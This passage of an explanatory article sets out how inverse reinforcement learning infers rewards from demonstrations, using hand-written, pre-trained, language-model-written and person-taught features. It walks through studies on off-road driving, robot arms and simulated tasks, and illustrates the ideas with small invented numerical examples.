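# Learned reward features in inverse reinforcement learning: pre-training on closed-form expressions and user data

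## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and why does it need features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone values from what they do. It produces a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour from a person or machine, called the demonstrator, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Roboticists use IRL to teach tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify. Economists developed a parallel set of methods, called dynamic discrete choice, to recover preferences from decisions over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that researchers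 in the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations.

Most IRL methods describe a situation through features, which are numerical measurements such as speed or the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Designers wrote these by hand for years, but many now train neural networks to compute them. This raises the question of whether the networks learn to measure what the demonstrator cares about.

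### The forward problem and its inverse

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R. For a robot arm carrying a cup, a state might list the joint angles and the positions of the cup and nearby objects, and an action might be a small movement of each joint. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions whose total reward is the sum of the rewards along it. Many papers also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

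In the inverse problem, the learner is given everything except R, and has a set of demonstrated trajectories instead. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated this with highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and many other things. They wrote that they could both drive but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Engineers in that position usually adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right, but recording a few minutes of driving is easier.

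Learning a reward can generalise better than behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. With behaviour cloning, the robot may learn to turn right at a particular junction but not what to do at one the demonstrator never visited. If it instead learns a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. This depends on inferring the right preference, which demonstrations alone cannot determine. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

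### Why a short list of features saves data

Suppose a designer picks k features, φ₁ to φₖ, each of which turns a state into a number. The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The weights w give the importance and the direction of each feature. Summing over the states of a trajectory τ gives

R(τ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over the states in τ

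A trajectory may run through thousands of states, but it enters the calculation only as k totals.

Abbeel and Ng turned this into a guarantee. They call a policy's average discounted feature totals its feature expectations. For any weights, the policy's expected reward is the weights times its feature expectations. If a robot finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one. The robot can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, without finding the true weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same observation.

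Their algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is at most ε.

The number of demonstrations that suffices for the guarantee is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The number of features appears in this formula and the number of states does not. As a practical estimate it is very loose. For 64 features, a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it comes to roughly 100,000 demonstrations.

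Experiments needed far fewer trajectories. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. A few trajectories brought their learner close to the demonstrator's performance, while methods that copied actions needed many more or never reached that level. The algorithm needed even fewer when they told it in advance which regions carried any reward. They also tried a driving simulator with 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One two-minute drive was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, though they could only judge this by eye because no true reward had been specified. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 after a demonstration of careful driving and +0.234 after one in which the driver tried to hit other cars.

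Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a finite feature set greatly shrinks the space of reward functions the learner has to choose among, so it takes less human input to single one out. At the other extreme, Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. It is the largest published application of IRL they know of.

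### A model of imperfect choice

People do not take the best available path every time. If a learner assumed that they did, one clumsy movement could rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, which makes better trajectories more likely without making them certain:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and when β is large the demonstrator almost always takes the best one. Since β and w appear only as a product, researchers often fix β at 1 and let the size of the weights set the scale. Rawat and Rust use the same exponential rule for single actions, with a noise scale σ that is the inverse of β.

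There are two different arguments for the exponential. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues looked for a probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches those totals. That distribution has the exponential form. Economists instead assume that a person always takes the best option but knows things the analyst cannot see. They represent this hidden knowledge by adding a random term to the value of each option. If the terms are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with one longer tail, the analyst observes the same exponential choice probabilities.

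In the economists' version, the noise can absorb an omitted consideration if it varies independently from one choice to the next. A laptop that sits on the same table all day doesn't vary this way, so a learner without a feature for it will fit its effects as well as it can with the features it has.

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the log-likelihood of N demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N:

L(w) = Σᵢ [β w·Φ(τᵢ) − log Z(w)]

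Differentiating the first term gives β times the demonstrated feature totals. Differentiating log Z gives β times the average of every possible trajectory's totals, each weighted by its probability under the current model. The gradient per demonstration is therefore

β × (average feature totals in the demonstrations − feature totals the model expects)

Fitting raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain less. It stops when the demonstrated and predicted totals match, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets out the same likelihood and gradient.

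Computing the model's expected totals takes the most work, because they run over every trajectory the demonstrator might have taken. In the classic procedure, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a backward pass computes how valuable each state is under the current weights, which determines the policy. A forward pass then computes how often that policy visits each state, and the weights take a step along the gradient. This works only when there are few enough states to enumerate and the learner knows the transition probabilities. It worked for route choice on a road network, where Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out paths by Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

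The trajectory formula as written also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Gammelli and colleagues note that in a random environment, the formula needs an extra factor for the probability of each transition. Entropy over whole trajectories also includes randomness from the environment as well as from the policy, which biases the model towards risky behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the policy.

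### Learning from comparisons

A person can also look at two trajectories and pick the better one, which is often less work than demonstrating. The same model applies, with two options in place of all possible trajectories:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to both trajectories' rewards doesn't change it. The gradient for a single answer is the chosen trajectory's feature totals minus the rejected one's, multiplied by β(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. This shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so unlikely answers change the weights much more than likely ones. Fitting comparisons takes much less computation because it doesn't require a sum over all trajectories,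 but each answer provides little information.

### A cup, a laptop and a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries a cup and should keep it away from a laptop in case it spills. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A person carries a cup across a table many times, each time choosing between two paths. Their true reward is minus the path's length, minus twice its closeness to the laptop, and β is 1.

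| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −2.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.7 |

Path B is better by 0.9, so the person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 71% of the time.

A learner whose only feature is length would fit these choices with a single weight. The person's average path length is about 1.36. At a weight of zero, the model picks each path half the time and its average length is 1.25, so the gradient is positive and the weight rises. It stops rising at +1.8, where the model takes path B 71% of the time, as the person does. Read at face value, the fitted reward implies that the person prefers longer paths, even though the true weight on length is −1.

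The data contain no evidence of the error. The model's predictions for this table are exactly right, and more recordings at the same table would only confirm them. A robot that chose its paths with these probabilities would earn as much true reward there as the person does, consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the demonstrator acted. In a room with no laptop and the same two path lengths, the person takes the short path about 62% of the time, while the fitted model still assigns the long one a probability of 71%. A robot that maximises the fitted reward does even worse, because it takes the longest detour available.

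Adding data from the empty room would help only partly. With equal numbers of choices from the two rooms, the best single weight on length is about +0.35, and the model predicts the long path 54% of the time in both. The true figures are 71% with the laptop and 38% without. The weight still has the wrong sign, but the poor fit is at least a warning that the model is wrong.

With a closeness feature as well, the learner can determine both weights from the two rooms together. Choices in the empty room fix the weight on length at −1, and choices near the laptop then fix the weight on closeness at −2. The feature would not be enough without the empty room, because at the laptop table a weight of +1.8 on length and zero on closeness fits just as well as the true weights. The learner therefore needs both the right feature and situations in which that feature varies separately from the others. Bobu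 and colleagues make a similar point about learning from very little data, noting that a robot shown one demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop might infer that the person likes curved trajectories.

### Why designers turned to learned features

How much an omission matters depends on what the designer left out. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder, their algorithm falls short of the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of that remainder. This limit is small if the remainder is a slight preference about lanes, but it can be large if the remainder is the penalty for holding a drink over a keyboard. Giving every state its own feature would leave no remainder, but a two-minute demonstration was enough only because the list of features was short.

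Combining the features with a more flexible formula does not solve the problem either. Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether it uses a weighted sum or a neural network. If two states have the same feature values, every such function gives them the same reward. In the cup example, no function of path length alone can distinguish a detour around a laptop from a pointless detour of the same length.

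The list of features therefore has to be complete, which Bobu and colleagues consider impossible for most real tasks, even for expert designers. A person at home may care about the laptop, the angle of the cup, the noise of the arm, a sleeping cat or something nobody thinks of until the robot makes a mistake. Each feature also needs a formula, and finding a good one can take a lot of trial and error. Abbeel and Ng had already named automatic feature construction as an important open problem in 2004.

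The most direct alternative to hand-written features was end-to-end deep IRL, in which one network learns the features and the reward together from the raw state. But many different networks can fit the same demonstrations, and the learner needs a large, varied dataset to tell them apart. A few demonstrations might again be enough if the features came from another source beforehand, such as a trusted formula or recordings of people made for another purpose.

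## What does pre-training on a closed-form expression add?

A closed-form expression is an explicit formula or rule. One such rule in robot driving classifies a patch of ground as an obstacle when the laser points on it differ in height by more than a set amount. Engineers pre-train a reward network by training it to reproduce the rule's output, then fit it to demonstrations. They pre-train it because the network learns very little from demonstrations alone about places where nobody drove.

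### Features from demonstrations alone

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) automates part of the designer's work. The designer still supplies a long list of simple measurements, called component features, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or at its lowest speed. The algorithm combines these into logical conjunctions, such as "in the right lane and at top speed", and keeps those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. It starts with no constructed features and alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step. The optimisation step searches for a reward over the whole state space that explains the demonstrations and stays close to what the current features can express. The fitting step then builds new conjunctions that reproduce this reward.

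Levine and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated highway with two drivers. A "lawful" driver avoided high speeds in the right lane, and an "outlaw" avoided them near police cars. Many of the component features were irrelevant to both. After learning from the lawful driver, the algorithm's car averaged a speed of 2.31, against the driver's 2.41, and the algorithm mispredicted 22.9% of the driver's actions. Abbeel and Ng's method, which has no step for discarding features, produced a car that averaged 1.05. It mispredicted 38.6% of the actions, only slightly better than the 42.7% of a random baseline. Levine and colleagues also point out that a designer can use the constructed features to transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features have a meaning.

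Each conjunction in a weighted sum is either true or false, so the reward can only jump between levels and cannot fall smoothly as a cup gets closer to a laptop. The designer also has to think of the components, and if nobody lists the laptop, no conjunction will contain it.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the first limitation by letting a neural network compute the reward. They kept the exponential model of imperfect choice and changed only the reward inside it, from a weighted sum to a network r(s) with parameters θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood then becomes

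∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]] × ∂r(s)/∂θ

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator visits state s, and E[μ(s)] is the expected frequency of visits under the model's current reward. Their difference is the error at that state. The last factor is the network's derivative, which is how much the reward of s changes for a small change in each parameter.

If the reward is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to the weights is φ(s), and the formula reduces to the gradient of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. As before, a planner computes the policy for the current reward, and the algorithm predicts the policy's state visits. The algorithm then propagates the errors back through the network to update its parameters.

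In the tests, the network had two hidden layers, and 30% of the actions in the simulated demonstrations were random. It matched the best existing methods on a public benchmark and beat them on a task whose true reward depended on complicated interactions between features. With wider convolutional filters, which cover a cell's surroundings as well as the cell itself, the network could also work fully end-to-end from a raw grid, without precomputed spatial features.

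### Where the gradient vanishes

If neither the demonstrator nor the planner ever visits a state, both terms of the error are zero, so the state contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever its current reward. Under the exponential model, every reachable state has some chance of being visited, but that chance is tiny if getting there greatly lowers the total reward, and so is the state's contribution to the gradient. The reward at such a state changes only as a side effect of parameter updates driven by other states.

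Demonstrations provide information about some of the places people avoid. If the planner's route cuts across a lawn and the drivers go around it, the error on the lawn is negative and the lawn's reward falls. Demonstrations don't provide this information about places the planner doesn't try during training, either because they lie off the route or because the network already happens to give them a low reward.

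In a real driving dataset, most of the map lies off the demonstrated paths. For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) collected demonstrations from 13 people who drove a modified golf cart on the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, every two weeks for a year. The driving covered over 120 km and yielded more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. Two laser scanners measured the surroundings, and the network received the mean height, height variance and visibility of each 25-centimetre cell in a 25-metre square grid. The grid has 10,000 cells, and a straight 15-metre path crosses about 60 of them. The planner's own paths add some more cells, but these cluster around the demonstrated path.

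The network still did better than the cost function (a cost is a negative reward) that the team had written by hand for the same vehicle. They set the threshold for driveable ground strictly enough to reject every path that led to a collision. At that setting, the best network wrongly rejected 21% of the paths people had driven, compared with 44% for the hand-written function. One of the other network designs rejected every path. All the networks also blurred the edges of obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which people mostly drive down the middle of a path, so the network learns features suited to open ground.

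Deep IRL is still used for driving. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible futures for safe candidate trajectories, then uses a deep IRL reward to pick the most human-like one. The learned reward only has to rank trajectories that the search has already selected as safe, so its errors in places no driver would go should do less damage.

### Training on a hand-written map first

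Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, tried to fill in the rest of the map before using any demonstrations. They applied a hand-written rule to every cell of the laser grid. The rule marks a cell as an obstacle if the range of heights in it exceeds a threshold, then widens each obstacle by the size of the vehicle. A computer can apply this rule to any number of scans, so nobody has to label them.

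They then trained the network to predict the resulting cost map from the laser data. This ordinary regression gives a training error in every cell, including those far from any path. Finally, they fine-tuned the network on the demonstrations using the visit-based gradient, and stopped early because the pre-trained network needed fewer iterations to converge.

The team shortened 25,000 demonstrations from the same 13 drivers to suit their motion planner, then used them to compare the rule with two copies of the network. One copy started from random parameters and the other from the pre-trained ones.

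| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Network without pre-training | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Network with pre-training | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. The negative log-likelihood is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the paths people took. The Hausdorff distance measures how far paths sampled from the model lie from the demonstrated ones.

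Learning from demonstrations without pre-training accounts for 8.9 of the 9.6 points of likelihood gained between the rule and the pre-trained network. Pre-training added the remaining 0.8. If these are natural logarithms averaged over trajectories, pre-training made a typical demonstrated path about twice as probable. It accounted for a larger share of the improvement in distance, about a third. The team gives one figure per method with no measure of spread, so it is hard to know how much of the smaller difference would appear again in a second training run.

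These measures also concentrate on the places where people drive, where the ordinary gradient already works. A second test was closer to the purpose of pre-training. It mixed driven paths with artificial ones that ended in collisions, and measured how well each cost function identified the driveable ones. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are driveable, and recall is the share of driveable paths that are accepted. The hand-written rule had high precision but low recall, so it was safe but would often leave the vehicle stuck. The pre-trained network had significantly higher precision than the randomly initialised one. Its precision was close to the rule's, and its recall was much higher.

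The team also examined places where they knew the rule failed. A slope can exceed the height threshold, so the rule marks it as blocked even though the cart can climb it. An underpass has the same problem, because laser points from the floor and the ceiling land in one cell. Stairs can stay under the threshold although no cart can drive on them. After fine-tuning, the pre-trained network treated slopes as driveable and stairs as obstacles, and it drew cleaner obstacle boundaries than the network without pre-training. The evidence is a handful of pictured scenes, with no count of how many slopes or stairs each network got right.

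Pre-training did not fix every error away from the demonstrations. All the learned maps, including the pre-trained one, showed false obstacles starting about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, the length of the demonstrated trajectories. The planner's paths sometimes went beyond that distance, but the demonstrated ones never did because the recordings had been cut off. The gradient therefore lowered the reward there as if the drivers had avoided the area. Fine-tuning can evidently introduce errors on open ground even when the network starts from a map that covers it.

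Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that pre-training helped because a network without it uses much of its capacity for a very specific representation of the ground around the demonstrated paths, while a pre-trained one can use the rest of its training to generalise more broadly. They did not test this. Comparison with a network pre-trained on a deliberately wrong map could have separated the value of the formula's content from the value of any sensible starting point. Early stopping may also have contributed by keeping the network close to the map it started from.

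### Four cells

In an invented example, a hand-written rule gives pavement, grass and stairs a reward of 0 and a slope a reward of −1. The drivers spend 70% of their visits on pavement and 30% on the slope. Planning with this rule gives expected visits of 60% on pavement and 40% on grass. The stairs lie off to one side, away from every route in the data.

If each cell has its own parameter, so that the derivative is 1 for the cell's own reward and 0 for the others, one gradient step of size 1 adds each cell's error to its reward.

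| Cell | Reward from the rule | Demonstrated visits | Model's visits | Error | Reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slope | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step moves the rewards for slope and grass in the right direction, and further steps would keep correcting them until the predicted visits matched the demonstrated ones. The reward for stairs stays at 0 however long training continues. If the cart later has to get down from a terrace by slope, grass or stairs, the updated rewards favour the stairs.

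Here the rule's mistake about stairs survives fine-tuning completely, yet the real network corrected it. The difference is that a real network has no separate parameter for each cell. Changing a parameter to raise or lower the reward of one kind of ground also changes the reward of others. For a small step, the change at the stairs is approximately

Δr(stairs) ≈ step size × Σₛ error(s) × k(s, stairs)

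where k(s, stairs) is the dot product of the network's derivatives at s and at the stairs. It measures how far the network treats the two alike. Suppose k is 0.5 for grass, 0.2 for the slope and 0 for pavement. The stairs then change by −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.14, and the cart begins to avoid them without ever having seen anyone do so.

Generalisation can just as easily be wrong. With an overlap of 0.1 for grass and 0.8 for the slope, the same step would raise the reward of the stairs by 0.20. Laser data could plausibly produce either pattern, since stairs rise like a slope but have sharp edges like a kerb. Pre-training may help by setting these overlaps. To reproduce the height rule, a network must learn to detect patterns of height all over the map, so later corrections can spread along those patterns.

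The real data also allowed a more direct correction. The many scenes recorded in Milton Keynes include stairs among their obstacles. If the rule marks a flight of stairs as free ground beside a demonstrated path, the planner will sometimes try to cut across it, which makes the error there negative. The network then applies what it learns in that scene to stairs elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this correction and how much from similarity to other kinds of ground.

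### Why train a network when the formula is known?

Fine-tuning a network pre-trained on the hand-written rule can correct mistakes inside the formula, which fitting a weight to the rule can't do. For example, a slope and a wall that both exceed the rule's height threshold get the same cost whatever the weight. The network still receives the original laser readings, in which a slope and a wall look different, so fine-tuning can separate them. If the rule measured exactly what drivers care about, copying it into a network would only add approximation error, and it would be better to keep the rule as a feature and fit its weight.

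Hand-written rules also depend on the hardware working as the designer expected. In *Watch This*, a 1° error in the angle of one laser scanner created phantom obstacles in front of the cart. The hand-written function then rejected 97% of the paths people had driven. The learned cost function rejected 53%, which is still poor but left the planner some usable routes. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the difference to the demonstrations, which had shown that the affected ground was driveable. They trained this network without a prior map. A map computed from the same faulty scans would also have contained the phantom obstacles, and pre-training on it would have taught the network to reproduce them.

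The formula therefore makes it easy to label ground that nobody drove on, and the demonstrations correct the formula where they can. A network that has already learned a simple concept can also label data for a larger one, and a reward can start from a cloned policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues were looking at a variant that keeps the formula and trains a network only on the difference between it and the cost that best explains the drivers' behavior.

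### Features that stay formulas

Once a network has learned a formula, an engineer can no longer read or edit the formula directly. Some recent methods keep every feature explicit and automate the search for good ones, as Levine and colleagues did, but build them from much richer components than yes-or-no ones.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) uses a vision-language model to write the features. The model receives the code of the simulated environment, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration, and returns the features as a Python function. IRL then sets their weights by training a policy on the current reward and comparing the policy's feature totals with those of the demonstration. The program sends both sets of totals back to the vision-language model, which revises the code, and the cycle repeats. A large mismatch suggests that the features omit something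 or measure it badly.

ELEMENTAL used GPT-4o and five demonstrations for each of nine simulated robot tasks. The main baseline was EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward function, including its weights, from a text description. ELEMENTAL scored higher on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. That average counts one task as a 100% gain because EUREKA never produced code that ran for that task. Ordinary IRL without the written features failed on most tasks. On one of them, teaching a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, it scored 0.88, compared with 8.49 for ELEMENTAL.

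Removing the revision cycle sharply lowered scores, to 5.05 on the ant task and from 22.97 to 0.02 on a robot-hand task. The pictures had a less consistent effect. Removing them reduced success at opening a cabinet from 0.36 to zero, but the best score on a pole-balancing task came from a version given pictures of random, failed behaviour.

To check whether GPT-4o was recalling published reward functions, Chen and colleagues altered the ant task. They reversed the order of the state variables, weakened gravity, or asked the ant to run backwards. ELEMENTAL's advantage over EUREKA averaged 41.3% across the original task and these three variants, and was largest for running backwards. This fits the researchers' view that language models are better at naming what matters in a task than at deciding how much it matters. ELEMENTAL took more computing time, at 168 minutes per task against 68 for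 EUREKA. All reported scores are the best of three runs, and the demonstrations came from trained policies whose reward the experimenters knew. The results therefore show that written features can recover a programmed objective, but it is harder to say whether they can capture preferences a person has not put into words.

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, select features statistically instead. The candidates are the state variables and products of two or three of them. Under the exponential model, a trajectory's log-probability increases linearly with its reward, so a feature that belongs in the reward should, when summed over each trajectory, correlate with the trajectory's probability. The algorithm estimates these probabilities from the demonstrations, ranks the candidates by their correlation with them,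 and keeps the top few. Maximum-entropy IRL then finds the weights.

The resulting rewards had between 10 and 20 parameters. The neural-network rewards had 609 and did worse on all four simulated walking and running tasks when trained on the same limited data. On a two-legged walker, for example, the selected formula led to a score of 3,108, compared with 1,856 for the better of the two network methods and 1,233 for features chosen by hand. The policy that supplied the demonstrations scored 4,242.

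An engineer can also read the formula. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, several terms multiply forward speed, which the true reward favours, and another penalises pitching. Over 150 trajectories, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one. Doubling the forward-speed coefficient raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, but speeds varied so much within each condition that the ranges overlap heavily. The formula also contains terms such as 1.03·s₁₀²·s₅, a product of two state variables with no obvious connection to running forward or saving effort. An engineer can see such a term in the formula, but needs to know the task to decide whether it belongs.

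The selection rule can miss an important feature that a good demonstrator keeps nearly constant, because it favours features that vary with how typical a trajectory is. If every demonstration stays well clear of the laptop, closeness to the laptop barely varies and so ranks low. Baimukashev and colleagues partly guard against this by adding trajectories from a half-trained policy and labelling them as improbable. They have not tried the method on real robots or human demonstrations.

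### How much does a wrong formula cost?

Formulas written by a designer, a language model or a selection algorithm can be wrong. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested this in a simulated building with eight zones. An operator chooses the insulation and airflow, and a climate controller responds by heating and cooling. The operator infers the controller's unknown reward with IRL, using squared temperature deviations and squared control effort as features. Each time the operator changes the building, it sees how the controller behaves under new conditions. The method also discards combinations of weights that the data barely determine.

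The score is the operator's return, which is negative, so values closer to zero are better. It was −129.6 with the correct features and −153.2 for an operator who ignored the controller's reactions.

| Change to the features | Operator's return |
|---|---|
| None | −129.6 |
| True reward also contains products of different zones' temperatures, which the features omit | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
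| Two irrelevant features added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.9 |
| Three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |

Leaving out the products did no measurable harm, and irrelevant features did little. The three wrongly fixed weights belonged to the features that varied least in the data, and Kusaka and colleagues explain that the method was already suppressing those directions. Errors in the feature set seem to do far less harm here than in the cup example, where one missing feature reversed the sign of a weight.

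Oddly, fixing three weights at their true values did the most harm. They make up about 80% of the total weight on temperature, so the operator knew most of the temperature part of the reward exactly, yet it did worse than when it estimated everything. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to restricting which weights can change. Another result suggests a further reason. In the test with omitted products, an operator that knew the controller's full reward scored between −171.4 and −155.8. They found that the true reward's steep penalties made the operator's updates unstable, while the estimated reward was smoother and easier to optimise against. Fixing the largest weights at their true values would bring back some of that steepness.

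A learner with the wrong features therefore outscored one that had the true reward. The operator's return measures how well an estimate guides the operator's decisions in this building, but it is a poor indicator of whether the features match the controller's goals.

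## How can a person teach a network one feature at a time?

Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop is teaching it both that closeness to the laptop matters and how long a detour is worth taking to avoid it. End-to-end deep IRL must learn both from the same demonstrations. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) proposes teaching them separately. The person first gives the robot data about a single feature, and a network learns to compute it. The robot then fits the reward weights with ordinary IRL, which may need only a few demonstrations or corrections.

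Data about a single feature can cover places that demonstrations leave out. For example, a careful demonstrator never holds a cup directly over a laptop, but a person teaching closeness to the laptop can put the robot's hand there on purpose. They can also give information about the feature at each state along a movement, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about a trajectory's total reward.

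Bobu and colleagues teach a network a feature by asking people to order states by the feature's value. They rejected the more obvious method, asking for the value itself in many different states, because people are unreliable at giving precise numbers and a network would need a very large number of answers.

### Feature traces

To record a feature trace, the person moves the robot from a state where the feature's value is highest to one where it is lowest, without letting the value rise on the way. For closeness to a laptop, for example, they place the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and guide it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

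Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of n states gives n(n−1)/2 ordered pairs. The network computes φ(s), and the Bradley–Terry model, with feature values in place of rewards, gives P(s above s′), the probability that the first state ranks above the second. The ordering loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to the order in the trace:

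L_ord = −Σ log P(s above s′), summed over pairs in which s comes before s′

Minimising this loss makes the feature fall along each trace, but it doesn't relate one trace to another. The network could let one trace run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0, although both began above the laptop. A second loss therefore pairs the starting state of each trace with the starting states of the others, and does the same with the end states:

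L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

For each pair, L_equiv is smallest when the two values are equal and both probabilities are one half. Training minimises L_ord + λ L_equiv, where λ balances the two terms.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. Ten traces of 20 states each give 1,900 ordered pairs, 190 per trace. They also give 90 equivalence pairs, 45 among the starts and 45 among the ends. With so few equivalence pairs, training can settle on a solution where the traces start at quite different values. Bobu and colleagues countered this by adding five copies of each equivalence pair and setting λ to 10.

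A person who can't start a trace at the feature's highest value or finish at its lowest can give a percentage to indicate this. If a trace starts where the feature is half as strong as it can be, the algorithm adds half of the feature's range to that starting value before comparing it with the others. The algorithm also rescales the network's output after each pass through the data, using the highest and lowest values so far, so that all features cover the same range and their weights can be compared.

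Traces do not determine the feature's shape between its extremes. If closeness c runs from 0 to 1, then c² satisfies exactly the same orderings and equalities. Suppose the person's true reward contains −2c. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0.5 is then worth 1 unit of extra path to them, and so is moving from 0.5 to 0. A robot that has learned c² and uses the same weight would value the first move at 1.5 and the second at 0.5, so it would tend to stop its detour too close to the laptop. No other weight would correct both values. The shape the network learns depends on how smooth its functions are and how the recorded states are spaced, neither of which the person chose to express their preferences.

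### How accurate were the features?

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a Jaco arm, a robot arm with seven joints. They picked six features with known formulas so that they could measure the errors:

- height above the table
- how far a cup is from upright
- horizontal closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm
- the same laptop feature, tested with the laptop in a new place
- closeness to a person, with a larger zone in front of them than at their sides
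- closeness to two objects and, to a lesser extent, to the line between them

An expert who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each feature, and 40 for the two that seemed hardest (the moved laptop and the pair of objects). A network with two layers of 64 units learned each feature from a random subset of that feature's traces. The team compared the network's output with the formula at 10,000 states spread over everything the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

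The errors were far below those of an untrained network, and most fell as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the formulas, which suggests that uncertainty about shape mattered little for features that mostly change steadily with distance. The network learned the two-object feature least accurately, finding roughly where the objects were but missing the finer structure between them.

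### Rewards built from taught features

In the 2021 experiments, the robot started with two of three features, both given as formulas, one of which had a true weight of zero. The expert taught it the third feature with traces, and the robot gave that feature an initial weight of zero. The expert then pushed the arm off its planned path, and the robot changed the new feature's weight in proportion to how much the push had changed the feature's total along the path.

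For comparison, the team trained a deep IRL network on expert demonstrations. This network also received the two known features. Its demonstrations began from varied starting points, and some focused only on the unknown feature. It also had more data, because demonstrations averaged 61 recorded states, while traces averaged between 30 and 40.

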